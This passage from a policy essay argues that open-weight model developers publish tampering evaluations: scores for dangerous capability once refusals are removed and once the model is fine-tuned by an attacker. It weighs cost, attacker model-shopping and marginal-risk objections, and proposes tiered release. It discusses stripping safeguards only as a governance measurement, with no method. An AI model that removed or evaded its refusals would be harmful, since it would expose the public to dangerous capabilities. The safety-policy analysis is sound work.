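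Cost is the main objection on behalf of small developers. It has little force for S1, since removing refusals is cheap and a developer can reuse its existing tests of dangerous capability. It has more force for S2, because few small developers could imitate the well-funded attacker that OpenAI assumed. Tse and colleagues would scale the effort to capability, with simplified evaluation for models well below the closed frontier and outside audits for models above it. A duty scaled this way would spare most small developers, provided regulators measured capability in each risk area rather than relying on computing power alone.

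Published results could also help attackers choose a model. Ranking models by S1 score would show which are most dangerous without their refusals, but this would add little, because versions with the refusals removed soon appear online and anyone can benchmark them. Ranking them by S2 score would show which learn dangerous tasks best, which could save an attacker several expensive experiments. Developers could reasonably publish S2 as a broad range, or as above or below a stated threshold, and give the exact figures to a regulator.

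Opponents can also appeal to marginal risk, but that argument supports publication more than it opposes it, at least for models near the open frontier. The argument is that if equally capable models are already available, a compulsory test burdens developers without making anyone safer. However, establishing that two models are equally dangerous after tampering requires altering and testing both. Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines reported altering the rival models it used for comparison, and DeepSeek will face the same problem whenever it ranks a model against the strongest open-weight alternative. If developers published S1 and S2 for each major release, the next developer would have a baseline.

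If a regulator receives a worrying report on the day a hosted model launches, it can still have access restricted. For an open-weight model, the same report would come too late to prevent the release. Under tiered release, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours, developers could begin with hosted access or a small group of vetted partners, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. They could publish their tampering results at that stage, while they can still withhold the weights.
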